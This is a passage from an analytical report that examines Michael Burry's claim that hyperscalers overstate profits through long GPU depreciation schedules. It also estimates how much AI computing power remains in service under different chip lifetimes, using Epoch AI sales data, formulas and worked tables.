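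The press reports on Burry's posts mention few of his assumptions. They give the length of Nvidia's product cycle, and the February reports add the 2.5-year life. They include no forecast of each company's chip purchases, no resale price and no split between chips and other equipment. Parker, who runs the investment firm Buxton Helmsley, cautions against adopting the dollar figures without a model that tracks each year's purchases through each company's depreciation schedule.

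Burry also stood to gain if investors believed him. At the end of September 2025, he held put options, which gain value when a share price falls, on about $187 million of Nvidia shares and about $912 million of Palantir shares. In January 2026 he disclosed that he had also bet against Oracle, according to Wallstreetcn's *Big short Burry shorts Oracle* (2026).

### A simple test of the arithmetic

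Suppose a company that owns no chips starts buying $100 billion worth every year, and the chips have no resale value. The table compares its annual depreciation expense, in billions of dollars, under six-year and three-year schedules.

| Year | Six-year schedule | Three-year schedule | Difference | Excess book value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7 | 33.3 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| 2 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 50.0 |
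| 3 | 50.0 | 100.0 | 50.0 | 100.0 |
| 4 | 66.7 | 100.0 | 33.3 | 133.3 |
| 5 | 83.3 | 100.0 | 16.7 | 150.0 |
| 6 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0 | 150.0 |

From the sixth year on, the company reports the same profit on either schedule. The overstatement is a matter of timing and persists only if spending keeps growing. If purchases grow by 30% a year indefinitely, the six-year schedule understates each year's depreciation by about 21% of that year's purchases.

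Even after spending levels off, the company carries its chips at $150 billion more on the six-year schedule than it would on the three-year one. If it stopped buying chips after the sixth year, its depreciation expense would be higher on the six-year schedule in each of the next five years, by a total of $150 billion. After an abrupt end to a spending boom, a company would therefore keep recording depreciation for several years on chips that, if Burry is right, no longer earn much.

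Burry's total of $176 billion is not large relative to what these companies now spend. In the table, purchases of $100 billion a year produce differences that add up to $100 billion over the first three years, so his total would correspond to purchases of $176 billion a year. If the chips last four years, the same total would require purchases of $352 billion a year. Brightman puts the hyperscalers' capital spending in 2026 at $650 billion. If two-thirds of that goes into servers, as in the Bank of Italy economists' estimate for a new AI data center, server spending would be about $430 billion. Chips bought before 2026 would reduce the difference somewhat, because they would soon be fully depreciated on a three-year schedule. Even so, a three-year life would probably mean more than $176 billion of missing depreciation.

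A change in depreciation has a smaller effect on profit after tax. When Amazon shortened the estimated life of some servers, depreciation rose by $889 million in the first nine months of 2025 and net income fell by $677 million as a result, according to *Depreciation of GPUs* (Usvyatsky, 2025). At that ratio, $176 billion of missing depreciation would overstate net income by about $134 billion.

Feeley calculates the effect for a single data center, using Zuckerberg's figure of roughly $15 billion for a gigawatt of capacity. He finds that depreciating this amount over four years instead of 5.5 adds about $1 billion to the annual expense. But at the SemiAnalysis price of $34,000 per kilowatt, the hardware alone would cost about $34 billion per gigawatt, so Zuckerberg's figure probably leaves out most of the chips. For $34 billion of hardware, the shorter life would add $2.3 billion a year.

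The table also assumes that the company keeps each batch of chips in its accounts for six years. If the chips became useless after three years and the company retired them, it would have to write off $50 billion at the end of the third year, and that year's profit would not be overstated. The overstatement lasts only if old chips stay in use while earning too little to justify their book value.

### From product cycle to useful life

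A chip can stay useful for more than two years even if a new one comes out every two years. Sherwood News points out that a depreciation schedule need not match the product cycle, just as a football team's best receiver can still contribute four years later as its third-best. An old chip's useful life depends on how much better the new chips are, particularly how much more work they do with the same electricity.

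*Mind The GAAP Again (2026)*, a blog post that supports Burry, compares Nvidia racks with the Toyota Camry. Toyota changes the car every year, and a new Camry loses 20% of its value in its first year, but it keeps some value for much longer than an Nvidia rack does. The comparison is a good argument that straight-line depreciation is too slow at first. It also shows that a product can last a long time even if a new version comes out every year.

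Burry's argument from the product cycle alone is weaker than his argument that older chips lasted because progress was slower. *The Depreciation Battleground* by MBI Deep Dives, an investor who holds shares on the other side of Burry's bet, summarizes the stronger argument. Nvidia now releases a new design every year instead of every 18 to 24 months, and each is so much more efficient that running its predecessors may no longer make sense. If so, the V100's long service is weak evidence of how long the H100 will last. But H100 rental prices rose in 2026 even as Blackwell chips shipped in large numbers.

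Burry also cites Satya Nadella, who said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that he did not want to get stuck with a massive number of chips from one generation, because later racks would need very different power and cooling. Burry concludes that the useful lives in Microsoft's accounts are fiction. MBI Deep Dives interprets the remark as a comment on the pace of investment. A company can spread its purchases over several generations and still expect to use each one for six years, moving older chips to work where speed matters less. For example, YouTube could analyze each day's new videos overnight on old A100s, since a 40-minute delay would not matter.

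If Nadella is right about power and cooling, some old chips may stay in use longer, because an owner whose building can't cool the newer racks can't replace its H100s until the site is rebuilt. The same limitation would lower the building's value, and Microsoft now depreciates its buildings over 25 years.

### The charge of fraud

An accounting life that turns out to be too long is not fraud under US rules. Usvyatsky, who writes a newsletter on corporate disclosures, says that critics calling the old estimate an error would have to prove that it was unreasonable given what the company knew at the time, or that the company failed to follow the rules. Pointing to better information that arrived later would not be enough. Fraud would generally also require intent.

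To change an estimate, a company also needs evidence that will satisfy its auditor. Parker notes that in early 2025 auditors approved both Amazon's shorter useful lives and Meta's longer ones. He thinks this shows how much discretion the rules allow, but the difference doesn't mean that either company was dishonest. Cooper examined Burry's accusation in September 2026 and was not persuaded that the companies' estimates are unreasonable.

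Usvyatsky's criticism fits the facts better than an accusation of fraud. Companies adopted the longer lives when many data centers held mostly ordinary servers, and she thinks they can fairly be criticized for not revisiting the estimate as GPUs became a larger part of the equipment. In December 2025 she guessed that companies using six years for GPUs would follow Amazon and shorten it.

### Replies from Nvidia, Alpine Macro and the operators

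Nvidia answered Burry in a memo to stock analysts in November 2025. *Nvidia rebuts critics in memo to analysts amid pushback campaign* (Reuters, 2025) describes the memo as part of an information campaign on Wall Street and social media. According to The American Bazaar, Nvidia defended its customers' depreciation schedules of four to six years and said that A100s from 2020 were still heavily used and had "meaningful economic value."

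This is a good answer to the claim that chips become worthless in two or three years, since A100s in their sixth year rented for more than they cost to run. It is a weaker answer to the claim that profits are overstated, because a chip can have meaningful value and still be worth much less than its book value. Nvidia also has no special authority on its customers' accounting.

In reply to the point about faster new designs, Alpine Macro estimated that newer software can make an A100 two to three times as fast as it was at launch, according to Fortune. It also expected demand for inference to grow much faster than demand for training. Inference often doesn't need the latest hardware, so an operator can run it on more old chips instead of fewer new ones.

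Both arguments depend on conditions that may not hold. If better software doubles the speed of every chip, the price of a given amount of work can fall by half, and the A100 then earns no more than before. Replacing one fast chip with several slow ones requires spare electricity, which many operators say they lack.

Operators gave more direct evidence. Besides CoreWeave's renewed H100 contract and AWS's claim that it had never retired a working A100 server, Google Cloud kept renting out the P100, a chip from 2016, until September 2026, according to Zeoli. Webull's *How Fast Does an AI Chip Depreciate* reports that CoreWeave's managers said customers stay with the H100 because its software is mature and engineers know it well. That advantage doesn't depend on a shortage, although it will weaken as engineers get used to Blackwell.

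### In use, but worth how much?

*Mind The GAAP Again* quotes Burry's reply that people who point to fully booked old chips confuse "physical utilization with value creation." He wrote that airlines keep old planes for the busiest holidays, but that those planes are barely profitable and not worth much.

An old plane or chip that is barely profitable still has some economic life left, so a six-year life can be right. Burry's example does support charging more of the cost in the early years. Zeoli, who favors such a schedule, thinks hyperscalers' margins look too high now even though six years is a realistic life. MBI Deep Dives agrees that an accelerated schedule may suit GPUs better and suspects that no finance chief wants to be the first to adopt one and report lower profits.

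If chips earn more in their early years, a large part of the overstatement Burry claims could be real even if the chips don't have short lives. The next table uses the earlier example of a company that buys $100 billion of chips a year and depreciates them in a straight line over six years. It shows how much depreciation the company would leave out in its first three years under different assumptions. The last three rows spread each chip's cost in proportion to its earnings, ignoring interest.

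| True pattern | Depreciation missed in the first three years |
|---|---|
| Three-year life, level earnings | $100 billion |
| Four-year life, level earnings | $50 billion |
| Five-year life, level earnings | $20 billion |
| Six-year life, earnings fall 30% a year | $66 billion |
| Six-year life, earnings fall 21% a year | $44 billion |
| Six-year life, earnings fall 8% a year | $16 billion |

If a chip's earnings fall by 30% a year, a company that correctly assumes a six-year life understates depreciation by two-thirds as much as one that makes the same assumption about chips that last only three years. The declines of 21% and 8% are for H100 contract rents, measured from early 2023 to October 2025 and to April 2026 respectively. Critics and defenders can therefore disagree by a factor of almost three just because one side's rent data ends six months later than the other's.

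Whether rents start falling again depends on whether the shortage lasts. *Mind The GAAP Again* predicts that old chips will lose their extra value when it ends. Operators' reports of strong demand don't settle the question. Burry points out that in November 2000, eight months after the stock market peaked, Cisco, the leading supplier of internet equipment, was still telling investors that it saw no sign of a slowdown. Parts shortages were also common that year.

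In May 2026, Burry still expected the shortage to end. He wrote in *The Heretic's Guide to AI's Stars Part III* (Burry, 2026) that Nvidia's largest customers were buying for a phase of training and benchmarking "that will not last." Rents had risen sharply by then, and they kept rising into the autumn.

### Who would lose

A shorter accounting life does not by itself cost a company any cash, but the company's costs do rise if the chips stop generating revenue sooner. A company that has to replace its fleet every three years instead of six must buy twice as many chips a year to keep the same number running.

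Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta could pay for this out of their profits from software, advertising and retail. Their shareholders would see lower earnings and less spare cash, but the companies would survive. Zuckerberg also said that if AI succeeds in general, other companies would want any computing power Meta didn't need. That demand would protect Meta if its own AI products failed, but not if there were a general glut of computing power.

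Some of the risk may not appear in the hyperscalers' accounts. A reader's comment on *Mind The GAAP Again* quotes a warning from the rating agency Moody's about data center leases. Some companies sign a short lease and promise to compensate the landlord if they don't renew and the building has lost value. US rules require them to record the renewal only if it is reasonably certain, which usually means at least 70% likely, and the compensation only if they are more than 50% likely to owe it. A company with a 60% chance of renewing therefore records neither. These promises cover buildings rather than chips, but a company whose chips lose their value early would have less reason to renew.

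Oracle is in a weaker position than the other four. Wallstreetcn reports that Burry called it a fragile company that depends on the story of surging demand for AI cloud services and lacks the other giants' safety net. According to *Mind The GAAP Again*, Morgan Stanley forecasts that Oracle's annual depreciation could rise from $4 billion in 2025 to $56 billion in 2029, or 28% of expected revenue. Other analysts expect 18%. Morgan Stanley's forecast assumes that GPUs last up to six years, so shorter lives would increase the annual expense.

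TIKR, an investment site, cites Oracle's cash flow as a warning sign. In its fourth quarter, Oracle reported net income of $6.15 billion but free cash flow of negative $1.87 billion. This shows how much Oracle was spending, but it isn't evidence that its chips are short-lived. Any company that pays for equipment now and depreciates it later will report more profit than cash while its purchases grow, even if it estimated the equipment's useful life correctly.

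Neoclouds have the most to lose, because they have few other sources of income and borrow heavily against their chips. Suppose a neocloud buys a $30,000 chip with a $24,000 loan, repaid in equal installments over five years. After three years it owes $9,600. On a six-year schedule the chip's book value is $15,000, so the loan looks safe. But if its earnings fall by 30% a year, the chip is worth about $7,700, and the lender loses at least $1,900 if the neocloud defaults. The loss would probably be larger, because chips resell for less than they are worth in use.

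Lenders can protect themselves by demanding faster repayment, and some already assume chips will last only three to four years. A long customer contract also helps, but only if the customer can pay. If many neoclouds default at once, their lenders would all have to sell the chips while prices are falling.

If a neocloud went bankrupt, its chips could go on working for whoever bought them. Feeley compares the chips with canals, railroads and long-distance fiber, which stayed useful for decades after many of the original investors had lost their money. Neocloud bankruptcies would therefore not show that the chips had short lives, and a company could fail even if its chips lasted a long time.

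According to FX Empire, Burry's view is that Nvidia is paid on delivery while the risk passes to others. The financing partnerships Nvidia arranged in 2026 help customers buy GPUs, but the final owner still has to keep the data center full and pay for its power and debt. Burry's view is mostly right, although Nvidia keeps some risk when it guarantees the chips' resale value.

### Write-downs by late 2026

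In February 2026, Burry estimated that the companies' assets would be overstated by $226 billion by the end of 2028. Mishra quotes him as writing that a $50 billion write-off might look small beside a market value of $3 trillion but would "loom larger should it come to that." The $226 billion is $50 billion more than the missing depreciation he estimated in November. The difference could come from depreciation missed before 2026 or from new assumptions about spending and chip life.

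As of late November 2026, no company seems to have written down AI chips on anything like this scale. The clearest loss on equipment that became obsolete early is still the roughly $920 million that Amazon recorded in late 2024, a year before Burry's post. Microsoft still depreciated its servers over two to six years as of June 2026, although Usvyatsky's guess would suggest a shorter range.

The lack of write-downs is only weak evidence for the companies' position, because the impairment test is lenient and the shortage has kept rents high. Rents are stronger evidence. H100s that customers were renting in the summer of 2023 reached three years of use in 2026, when the chip rented for close to $3 an hour. That price is hard to reconcile with a life of two to three years, at least during a shortage. But most of Burry's $176 billion concerns chips that companies bought in 2026 or will buy later,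 and none of those will be three years old before 2029.

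## Chip lifetimes and the amount of computing power installed

If AI chips last only three years, the world has less computing power in service than the total sold. The gap is small now because sales have grown so fast that most of the computing power ever sold is in chips less than two years old. It would become large if purchases slowed.

### When frontier training ends

A chip design's frontier-training life is the easiest of the four lifetimes for outsiders to measure, because developers publish their models. Epoch AI has calculated it for 12 designs that developers seem to have stopped using to train frontier models.

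| Designs | Number | Median life | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 and newer | 5 | 3.9 years | 2.3–4.5 years |
| Older than the V100 | 7 | 2.6 years | 0.6–3.7 years |

Newer designs therefore stayed at the frontier for longer, even though chips kept improving. Part of the increase may come from how developers chose chips. Before the V100, they spread their work over many designs and trained only 2.1 frontier models on each, on average, compared with 9.3 for the V100 and later designs. When a design is used for only one or two frontier models, the last is likely to come early.

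The median for the newer designs is probably a little too low. Epoch AI left out two designs because developers had trained frontier models on them within the past seven months, which is the same problem of censored lifetimes that came up with Titan. If both designs last longer than 3.9 years, the median will rise, though to no more than 4.5 years. Epoch AI also doesn't know which chips trained 24 of 88 frontier models, and nine of those could affect the results. Identifying the chips could lengthen a design's measured life but not shorten it, because it can only move the last known use to a later date.

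Most buyers get less than the full 3.9 years of frontier training from their chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about half of its H100s and H200s after June 2024, about 21 months after H100 shipments began. If the H100 stays at the frontier for 3.9 years, buyers of those later chips could use them for frontier training for at most a little over two years.

Chips that are no longer used to train frontier models can still run inference or train smaller models. When Epoch AI looked at all notable models instead of only the frontier ones, it found one chip design still being used to train them 6.5 years after its release. Most chips may never train a frontier model, since Epoch AI thinks most AI computing power probably doesn't go to the leading AI developers. A count of the world's working chips therefore has to start from sales.

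### Estimating the stock from sales

Epoch AI estimates how many chips Nvidia has sold from the computing revenue that the company reports each quarter. It splits this revenue among chip models using Nvidia's comments to investors, then divides each model's share by an estimated average price. The results roughly match Jensen Huang's statement that Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI's estimates are 4.3 million and 2.5 million.

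Other manufacturers disclose less. Epoch AI estimates the number of Google's TPUs from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them, and the number of Huawei's chips from analysts' reports. For Amazon's Trainium2 chip, it first estimated 2.5 million units from evidence about data centers. Amazon then disclosed that 1.4 million had "landed," and Epoch AI cut its estimate. Most of its uncertainty ranges for individual chips span a factor of about two.

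Epoch AI converts different chips into H100-equivalents so that it can add them up. It divides the number of 8-bit calculations a chip can do per second, according to its specifications, by the H100's number. An A100 counts as 0.32 H100-equivalents and a B200 as 2.5. The unit leaves out memory and the connections between chips, which can matter more in practice than specified speed.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave the first total for global AI computing power, more than 15 million H100-equivalents. It was published on January 8, 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch AI later raised the total to about 20 million by the end of 2025, more than half of it sold that year. iXBT.com's *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports that the total grew by a factor of 2.6 between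 the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates, adjusted for the lower Trainium2 figure, add up to about 12 million by mid-2025, so growth by that factor would bring the total to about 32 million by mid-2026.

The computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to an October 29, 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. In January, Epoch AI had estimated that it had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but that period included 2023, when sales grew about sixfold. Epoch AI also sees signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but it doesn't consider them statistically significant and suggests they may reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips.

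These totals count chips sold, including any that have since failed or been retired. Epoch AI assumes that a chip typically lasts three to six years, but it uses this assumption only to justify starting its Nvidia count in 2022.

### Subtracting the retired chips

Suppose that sales of computing power grow by a factor *g* every year and that every chip retires after exactly *L* years. If the latest year's sales are *S*, the total ever sold is

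*S* + *S*/*g* + *S*/*g*² + … = *S* × *g*/(*g* − 1)

Only the first *L* terms are still in service, and they add up to

*S* × *g*/(*g* − 1) × (1 − *g*^(−*L*))

The share of all computing power ever sold that is still in service is therefore

1 − *g*^(−*L*)

The retired chips are those sold more than *L* years ago, and the total sold by then was 1/*g*^*L* of today's total.

| Yearly growth in sales | Three-year life | Four-year life | Six-year life |
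|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 94% | 97% | more than 99% |
| 2.3 times | 92% | 96% | 99% |
| 1.6 times | 76% | 85% | 94% |
| 1.3 times | 54% | 65% | 79% |

If sales grow by a factor of 2.3 a year, the stock of computing power is only 8% larger when chips last six years than when they last three. If sales grow by a factor of 1.3, it is 46% larger. If sales are flat, the stock equals yearly sales times the chip lifetime in years, so doubling the lifetime doubles the stock.

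Sales haven't grown at a steady rate, but Epoch AI's quarterly estimates allow a direct calculation. If every chip retired after three years, then by mid-2026 owners would have retired everything sold before mid-2023, which is about 0.6 million H100-equivalents, or 2% of the total. This is lower than the 6% that the formula gives at a growth factor of 2.5, because sales grew so fast in 2023. Even a two-year life would remove only about 11%. Critics and defenders of six-year depreciation schedules can therefore roughly agree on how much computing power the world has, since their disagreement about chip lifetimes affects the total much less than the uncertainty about sales does.

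In an earlier study of Nvidia chips alone, Epoch AI estimated that Ampere, the A100's family, made up 87% of installed computing power at the end of 2022 and 21% two years later. Ampere's share fell because the total more than quadrupled while the amount of Ampere computing power hardly changed.

That study is also a partial test of the formula, because it subtracted failed chips. Epoch AI assumed lifetimes follow a bell curve with an average of five years and a standard deviation of 1.5 years, and then tried averages of three and nine years. The stock at the start of 2025 was 3 × 10²¹ calculations per second with the three-year average and 4 × 10²¹ with the nine-year average. It grew by a factor of 2.3 a year in both cases.

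Even allowing for rounding, a gap of 3 to 4 seems larger than the table suggests. This is because some chips fail well before the average age. If lifetimes vary, the share still in service is 1 minus the average of *g*^(−*T*), where *T* is the life of an individual chip. With Epoch AI's bell curve and a three-year average, this gives about 84% instead of 92%. Early failures lower the share so much because they affect the most recent, and therefore largest, batches.

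Epoch AI chose a chip lifetime of five years as a midpoint between about three years, based on Titan's failures, and nine, based on GPU interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 training run. Both figures are mean times between failures, and Epoch AI notes that not all of these failures were fatal. The average physical life of a chip is therefore probably longer than five years, though owners may retire chips before they break.

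### Adding random failures

The next table adds a constant failure rate to the example. It assumes that nobody replaces failed chips and that chips start failing the year after they are sold. A rate of 1% a year is slightly above the replacement rates on the Delta supercomputer. People often calculate the 9% rate from the Llama 3 run by counting interruptions as dead chips.

| Retirement age | Failures per year | In service, sales growing 2.3 times | In service, sales growing 1.3 times | Stock if sales are flat |
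|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | None | 92% | 54% | 3.0 years of sales |
| 3 years | 9% | 88% | 51% | 2.7 years of sales |
| 6 years | None | 99% | 79% | 6.0 years of sales |
| 6 years | 1% | 99% | 78% | 5.9 years of sales |
| 6 years | 9% | 93% | 68% | 4.8 years of sales |

When sales more than double every year, a 9% failure rate removes almost as much computing power as cutting the retirement age from six years to three, but the retirement age matters much more when sales are flat. A fast-growing stock consists mostly of young chips, so what happens to chips in their first two years affects the total more than any wear in their fifth. A wave of failures like Titan's, which began in the machine's third year, would hardly change the world's total today unless it affected recently bought chips.

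If a manufacturer replaces a failed chip under warranty, the installed stock stays the same. The replacement may bring in no revenue, in which case the failed chip should not be subtracted from an estimate based on sales.

### Sold, installed, powered and working

A chip that Nvidia has sold may be in a warehouse, installed but not yet powered, or powered but broken or idle. Epoch AI tries to count chips that manufacturers have delivered, whether or not they are running in a data center yet.

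While sales grow quickly, the delay before installation reduces the computing power in service more than retirement does. If every chip starts running *d* years after its sale, the share of all computing power sold that has started running is *g*^(−*d*). At a growth factor of 2.5, a three-month delay, which Epoch AI assumes in the Nvidia study, leaves 20% of all the computing power ever sold not yet running, and a six-month delay leaves 37%. Retirement after three years would remove only 6%. If sales grew by a factor of 1.3 instead, a three-month delay would keep 6% out of service, while retirement after three years would remove 46%.

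It is hard to tell how many delivered chips are running. For example, Amazon said that 1.4 million of its Trainium2 chips had "landed" by early February 2026, while Epoch AI estimates that about 1 million were online at two large sites at the end of 2025. Some of the other 400,000 were probably running elsewhere, but "landed" could also include chips that Amazon had received but not yet switched on.

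A shortage of electricity can also delay installation. The 15 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's first total would draw over 10 gigawatts at full load, about twice New York City's average consumption. Cooling and other equipment roughly double the power a data center needs, so running all the chips at once would take over 20 gigawatts.

The share of powered chips that are busy is even less certain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China's inference work would keep 237,000 H100s busy around the clock. The article assumes that inference chips are in use 55% of the time, so the work would need 431,000 of them, and adds 128,000 for training. It estimates that only 20% of China's whole fleet is running at any moment, which implies a fleet of 2.8 million H100-equivalents. A separate count of chip supplies gave about 2.7 million.

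The agreement is less impressive than it looks. The last division seems to count some idle time twice, because the sum already allows for chips waiting for work. Dividing only the busy chips by 20% would give about 1.7 million. Both percentages also come largely from conversations, and the plausible range for the whole fleet is 10% to 30%. The answer varies by a factor of three across that range, far more than any dispute about chip lifetimes could change it at present.

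### If purchases slow

The retirement age matters much more for forecasts than for today's total. Suppose annual sales of computing power grow by a factor of 2.5 each year until they reach 100 units in year 0, then stay at that level.

| Year | Stock, three-year life | Stock, six-year life | Total ever sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 156 | 166 | 167 |
| 1 | 240 | 265 | 267 |
| 2 | 300 | 362 | 367 |
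| 3 | 300 | 456 | 467 |
| 4 | 300 | 540 | 567 |
| 5 | 300 | 600 | 667 |

In year 0, the stocks for three-year and six-year chip lives differ by only 6%. The stock stops growing after two years if chips last three years, but grows for five years and ends up twice as large if they last six. Companies bought roughly 20 million H100-equivalents between mid-2025 and mid-2026. If they kept buying that amount every year, the stock would level off at about 60 million with a three-year life or about 120 million with a six-year life. A total that leaves out retirements, as Epoch AI's does, would be fairly accurate for several years if chips last six years, but more than twice the true stock by year 5 if they last three.

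The difference would be more visible if purchases fell. If sales dropped to 50 units a year after year 0, the stock of three-year chips would be 150 units in year 3, slightly below its year 0 level. The stock of six-year chips would be 306 units, almost twice its year 0 level.

Sales of computing power can grow even when spending slows, because new chips usually do more per dollar. If the price of computing power falls by 30% a year, as *To Store or To Regenerate?* estimates, constant spending buys 1.43 times as much each year as the year before. In the long run, the installed stock would then be 34% larger if chips lasted six years than if they lasted three. The flat sales in the table would require spending to fall by 30% a year, rather than just stop growing. However, the shortage of 2026 has interrupted the fall in prices for some buyers, and if the shortage continued, flat spending could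 mean flat sales.

Growth in chip purchases seems likely to slow. Epoch AI notes that spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and that a faster buildout would require dramatic economic changes. If purchases grow by a constant factor *g* each year and chips last *L* years, a share *g*^(−*L*) of each year's purchases replaces retired chips. With a three-year life, this share is 6% at a growth factor of 2.5, 46% at 1.3 and 100% when sales are flat. Replacement could therefore grow from a small part of the budget during a boom to most of it later, even if the chips themselves don't change.

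The retirement age may change when purchases slow, because owners keep chips in use longer in a shortage and retire them sooner in a glut. If purchases slow because factories can't make enough chips, the stock will shrink less than a fixed life implies. A forecast that combines weak demand with six-year lives probably overestimates the number of chips running, although owners could switch some retired chips back on if demand recovered.

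### Counting chips instead of computing power

Retirements affect the number of chips more than their total computing power, because the number grows more slowly. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates imply that companies bought about 1.2 times as many chips per month in the first nine months of 2025 as in 2024, but about 2.4 times as much computing power, mostly because the chips were faster.

If both rates continued for many years and chips lasted three years, 93% of all the computing power ever sold would be in service, but only 42% of the chips. If chips lasted six years, the shares would be over 99% and 67%. The share of chips in service today is higher because the number sold each year rose steeply before 2025. That growth can also speed up again. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, 65% more than in the previous quarter.

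Old chips account for even less of the total capacity under a measure that gives newer chips more credit. Epoch AI's index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when it runs AI agents, taking memory and connections into account. By this index, a GB300 is worth eight H200s, and the capacity of all chips sold grew by a factor of 4.6 in the year to mid-2026. At that rate of growth, 99% of the capacity would remain in service even if chips lasted only three years. The index is a modeled estimate, however, and in a test with the language model Kimi K3, the GB300 processed only about half as much as the index predicted.

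The number of chips is a poor guide to computing power, though it matters for estimating how many used chips will reach the market, how many need repairs or how many a government would have to track. At full load, 1,000 A100s draw 400 kilowatts and provide about 315 H100-equivalents. The same 400 kilowatts could run about 333 B200s, which provide about 840 H100-equivalents. An owner short of electricity who made this switch would have two-thirds fewer chips but 2.7 times as much computing power.
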